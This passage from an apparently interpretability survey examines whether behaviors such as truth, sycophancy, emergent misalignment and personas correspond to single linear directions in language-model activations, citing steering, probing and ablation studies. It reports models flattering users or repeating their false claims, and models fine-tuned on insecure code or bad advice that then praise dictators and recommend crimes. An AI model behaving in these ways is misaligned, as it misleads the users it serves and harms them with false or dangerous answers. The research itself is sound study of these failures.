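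Their steering results fit this alternative. They removed directions that worked in all domains, extracted further ones for each domain, and steered Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions. The domain-specific directions raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, changing the ratio of the two probabilities by 5% to 7%. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination of domain-specific ones, and that only those affect the output.

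Their paper also has a lesson for every comparison of angles between directions. The ordinary cosine similarity between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data. A version that weights directions by $\Sigma$, the covariance of the test activations, explained 98%:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}} .$$

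This quantity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The test domain's own probe was nearly perfect, so another probe whose scores correlate with it must also do well, which makes the 98% less surprising. The result still means that two probes can be nearly perpendicular and give almost the same answers, so perpendicular truth probes alone don't show that a model has several notions of truth.

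### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, usually instead of being truthful. Several studies had steered it with a single vector. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) divided it into sycophantic agreement, in which the model repeats a user's false claim, and sycophantic praise, such as telling the user "You are brilliant". They compared both with genuine agreement, in which the model repeats a user's true claim. They used arithmetic problems and simple facts, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user made no claim.

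Each behavior's direction was the difference of means between responses that showed the behavior and all other responses. In Qwen3 30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10, but only 0.07 by layer 25. The cosine rose somewhat from layer 30. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both in all layers. Averaged over layers, steering with the sycophantic-agreement direction changed the rate of that behavior by 16.6 percentage points and the rates of the others by at most about 1 point.

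Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the three behaviors have distinct representations. For praise, the evidence is good. For the two kinds of agreement, an ordinary agreement direction and a truth direction would produce the same results. Suppose a response shifts the activation by $\alpha$ along one axis if it agrees with the user and by $\beta$ along a perpendicular axis if it is true, and that all four combinations are equally common. The difference of means is then proportional to $(\alpha, -\beta)$ for sycophantic agreement and $(\alpha, \beta)$ for genuine agreement, and their cosine is

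$$\frac{\alpha^2 - \beta^2}{\alpha^2 + \beta^2}.$$

In early layers, before the model has computed whether the answer is true, $\beta$ is close to 0 and the cosine is close to 1. When the two signals become equally strong, the cosine drops to 0. The formula is the same as the one for affirmative and negated statements, with agreement and truth in place of $g$ and $q$.

The same two signals could explain the selective steering. Adding $(\alpha, -\beta)$ pushes the model toward agreement and toward falsehood. Both pushes favor repeating a user's false claim, but they oppose each other when the claim is true, and genuine agreement hardly changes. Genuine agreement also started at its maximum and sycophantic agreement near zero, which limited the possible side effects.

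In either description, agreement spans a plane, and the data don't determine whether its natural axes are "sycophantic" and "genuine" or "agreeing" and "true". When $\alpha = \beta$, the two pairs of axes differ by a 45-degree rotation, so this is the rotation problem that Gould raised about intelligence. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty. One test would be to look for a truth direction in statements with no user present and check whether it lies in this plane.

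Another division gave different answers in different models. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated giving in on a fact from adopting a user's opinion after first taking a neutral position. The table compares the two kinds:

| | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two steering vectors | 0.84 | -0.11 |
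| AUROC of the factual probe on facts, then on opinions | 0.98, 0.91 | 0.91, 0.61 |
| AUROC of the opinion probe on opinions, then on facts | 0.93, 0.87 | 0.92, 0.70 |

In Llama, steering with two separate vectors lowered opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 14% for one combined vector, but lowered factual sycophancy only to 9%, compared with 11%. Two adjustable strengths can hardly do worse than one, so the larger gain on opinions is more informative. Baez and colleagues caution that unnoticed differences between the datasets may remain. Each model produced its own examples, so these differences could also vary between models. Still, Gemma's results show that two kinds of the same behavior do not always have separate directions.

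The earlier success of single sycophancy vectors is consistent with these findings. Vennemeyer and colleagues use Belrose's argument for the difference of means to explain why a vector computed from a mixture of behaviors still pushes each of them in the right direction on average.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained models to write insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to programming.

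The strongest evidence for a shared direction comes from *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Soligo, Turner and colleagues. They computed a difference of means from the activations of a misaligned model and found similar directions in models trained on different datasets, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. They could also induce or reduce misaligned answers by intervening on the direction.

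The method would have yielded one direction in any model, but it did not guarantee that directions from separately trained models would agree.

However, the datasets had a common format. In each, a user asked for advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, and the assistant gave bad advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, added datasets in other formats and compared the resulting directions, averaging the cosines over all layers:

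| Model | Training sets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | -0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences written as code | -0.12 |

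In Qwen, the direction from medical advice was closer to one from a different topic in the same conversational format than to one from the same medical content written as code, which suggests a method factor. Moving a dataset into or out of code also cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average, so models trained on code may provide fewer clear examples for computing a direction.

Li and colleagues then ablated directions in the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Ablating the model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. Overlap between the two directions can't easily explain the increase, because their cosine is between -0.10 and 0.02 at every layer, so ablating one removes at most 1% of the other's squared length. The insecure-code direction may carry something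 that suppressed misaligned answers in the medical model, or ablating it may disrupt the model more generally. Ablating a random direction at the same layer would help distinguish these explanations.

Li and colleagues propose that misalignment spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. They measured how far each test prompt's activation in the original model lay from the average activation on the training prompts. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, more distant prompts produced less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of -0.73. That figure comes from the best layer and from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the correlation is probably weaker for individual prompts. For the advice datasets, open-ended questions, which leave more room for a harmful answer, also lay closer to the training data.

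*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also supports the concern about surface properties of the data. It reports that differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once.

Pooling many kinds of misbehavior can still produce a dominant dimension. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) is a benchmark covering 13 training sets and behaviors such as deception, sycophancy and abuse. The first component accounts for 77.5% of the variance in its pooled results. As with intelligence tests, a large general component does not show that a single mechanism is behind the results.

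### Personas

One explanation for emergent misalignment is that narrow training makes a model adopt a bad character. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues extracted a direction for a trait such as evil by comparing a model's activations under opposite system prompts. They found that narrow training shifted models along such directions.

The method gives one vector per trait. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) instead kept four directions for each of four subject areas in Qwen2.5 14B. The model read the same response twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious, so the words of the response could not contribute to the difference between the two readings. Nadaf then stacked the differences from many pairs and kept the leading singular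 vectors.

The persona subspaces from the four areas, including programming, overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones score 0.0008. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.80, so this kind of sharing isn't unique to personas. However, most of the shared persona subspace lay outside the shared style subspace. Nadaf fixed the number of directions at four, so the result doesn't show how many the model uses.

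Removing the persona subspace from the activations throughout training on bad examples lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Adding the persona subspace to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. The first result is weaker evidence than it appears that broad misalignment depends on the subspace, because the removal also prevented the model from learning the narrow behavior. It may have blocked all learning from the bad examples, not just the spread of misalignment to other topics.

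Nadaf also reports that separately trained misaligned models shared a direction, with a cosine of 0.90. All of these models were trained on bad advice, so the result is consistent with Soligo and colleagues' finding but doesn't resolve Li and colleagues' objection about code. The persona subspaces covered programming, but they came from system prompts rather than from models trained on insecure code.

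Li and colleagues doubt that a change of character explains emergent misalignment. When they told the original models to be evil, the harmfulness of the answers had an average correlation of only -0.08 with distance from the training data across four models, compared with -0.75 for models trained on insecure code. But the correlation under the evil prompt varied widely, from -0.66 in Olmo, where it was as strong as after training, to 0.69 in Gemma.

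*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) compares directions for many traits with psychological data from people. Hsu and colleagues adapted the persona-vector method to extract one direction for each of 16 subscales, including empathic concern, loneliness and extraversion, from seven psychological questionnaires. They then checked whether traits that correlate in 272 Taiwanese students have similar directions in a model. The cosines between directions agreed with the human correlations at $r = 0.66$ in the chat version of Qwen2.5 14B, but at no more than 0.14 in any of the seven base models. This suggests that a persona is a set of related directions rather than a position on one line. Hsu and colleagues note that they have not shown that the models use these directions to answer questions about personality.

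### Features that do not split into single directions

Truth and agreement each take two dimensions in some layers, but two separate yes-or-no properties can describe each plane. The circles that Engels and colleagues found for weekdays and months are different because no choice of axes divides them into simpler parts.

Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if it cannot be split into two statistically independent parts and is not a mixture in which some of the inputs vary in fewer dimensions than the rest. They test the first condition by rotating the axes to make the two coordinates as independent as possible and measuring the dependence that remains. They test the second by looking for a line that passes close to a large share of the points.

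The truth plane fails the first test because its coordinates, $\tau$ and $\tau p$, are independent when the statements are balanced. A circle passes both tests. Its coordinates depend on each other however we rotate the axes. On a unit circle, for example, if the first is 1, the second must be 0. A circle also passes the second test because no straight line passes close to most of its points.

This affects steering, because moving each day to the next requires a rotation, and adding a fixed vector can't do that. If the seven days lie at equal steps around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at $(1, 0)$ and Tuesday at $(0.62, 0.78)$, the vector from Monday to Tuesday is $(-0.38, 0.78)$. Adding it to Friday, at $(-0.90, -0.43)$, gives $(-1.28, 0.35)$, which is closest to Thursday rather than Saturday. A difference of means between activations for Mondays and Tuesdays would still yield a direction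 that separates those two days well, so the problem would show up only in tests on the other five days.

### Which single directions survived wider data

| Behavior | Where one direction held | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Simple facts and their negations, in later layers | Counting, multi-step arithmetic, lying to please a user |
| Sycophancy | Facts and opinions in Gemma 3 12B | Agreement and praise; facts and opinions in Llama 3.1 8B |
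| Emergent misalignment | Models trained on bad advice or on aesthetic preferences in conversation | Models trained on code |
| Persona | One trait at a time | Sixteen traits together |
| Weekdays and months | Nowhere, if all the days or months are included | All the days or months |

Truth comes closest to having a single direction, because negations were a fair test and the two directions merged as the model processed the statement. The shared direction for emergent misalignment held across topics but not across formats. Sycophancy split into separate directions most easily, although part of that split may only reflect the difference between true and false answers.

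The failures also differ in how informative they are. Steering along the praise and agreement directions has different effects, which is good evidence that the directions are separate. The evidence for counting and arithmetic is weaker because it comes only from probes. A probe can fail on new data because it learned something specific to its training set.
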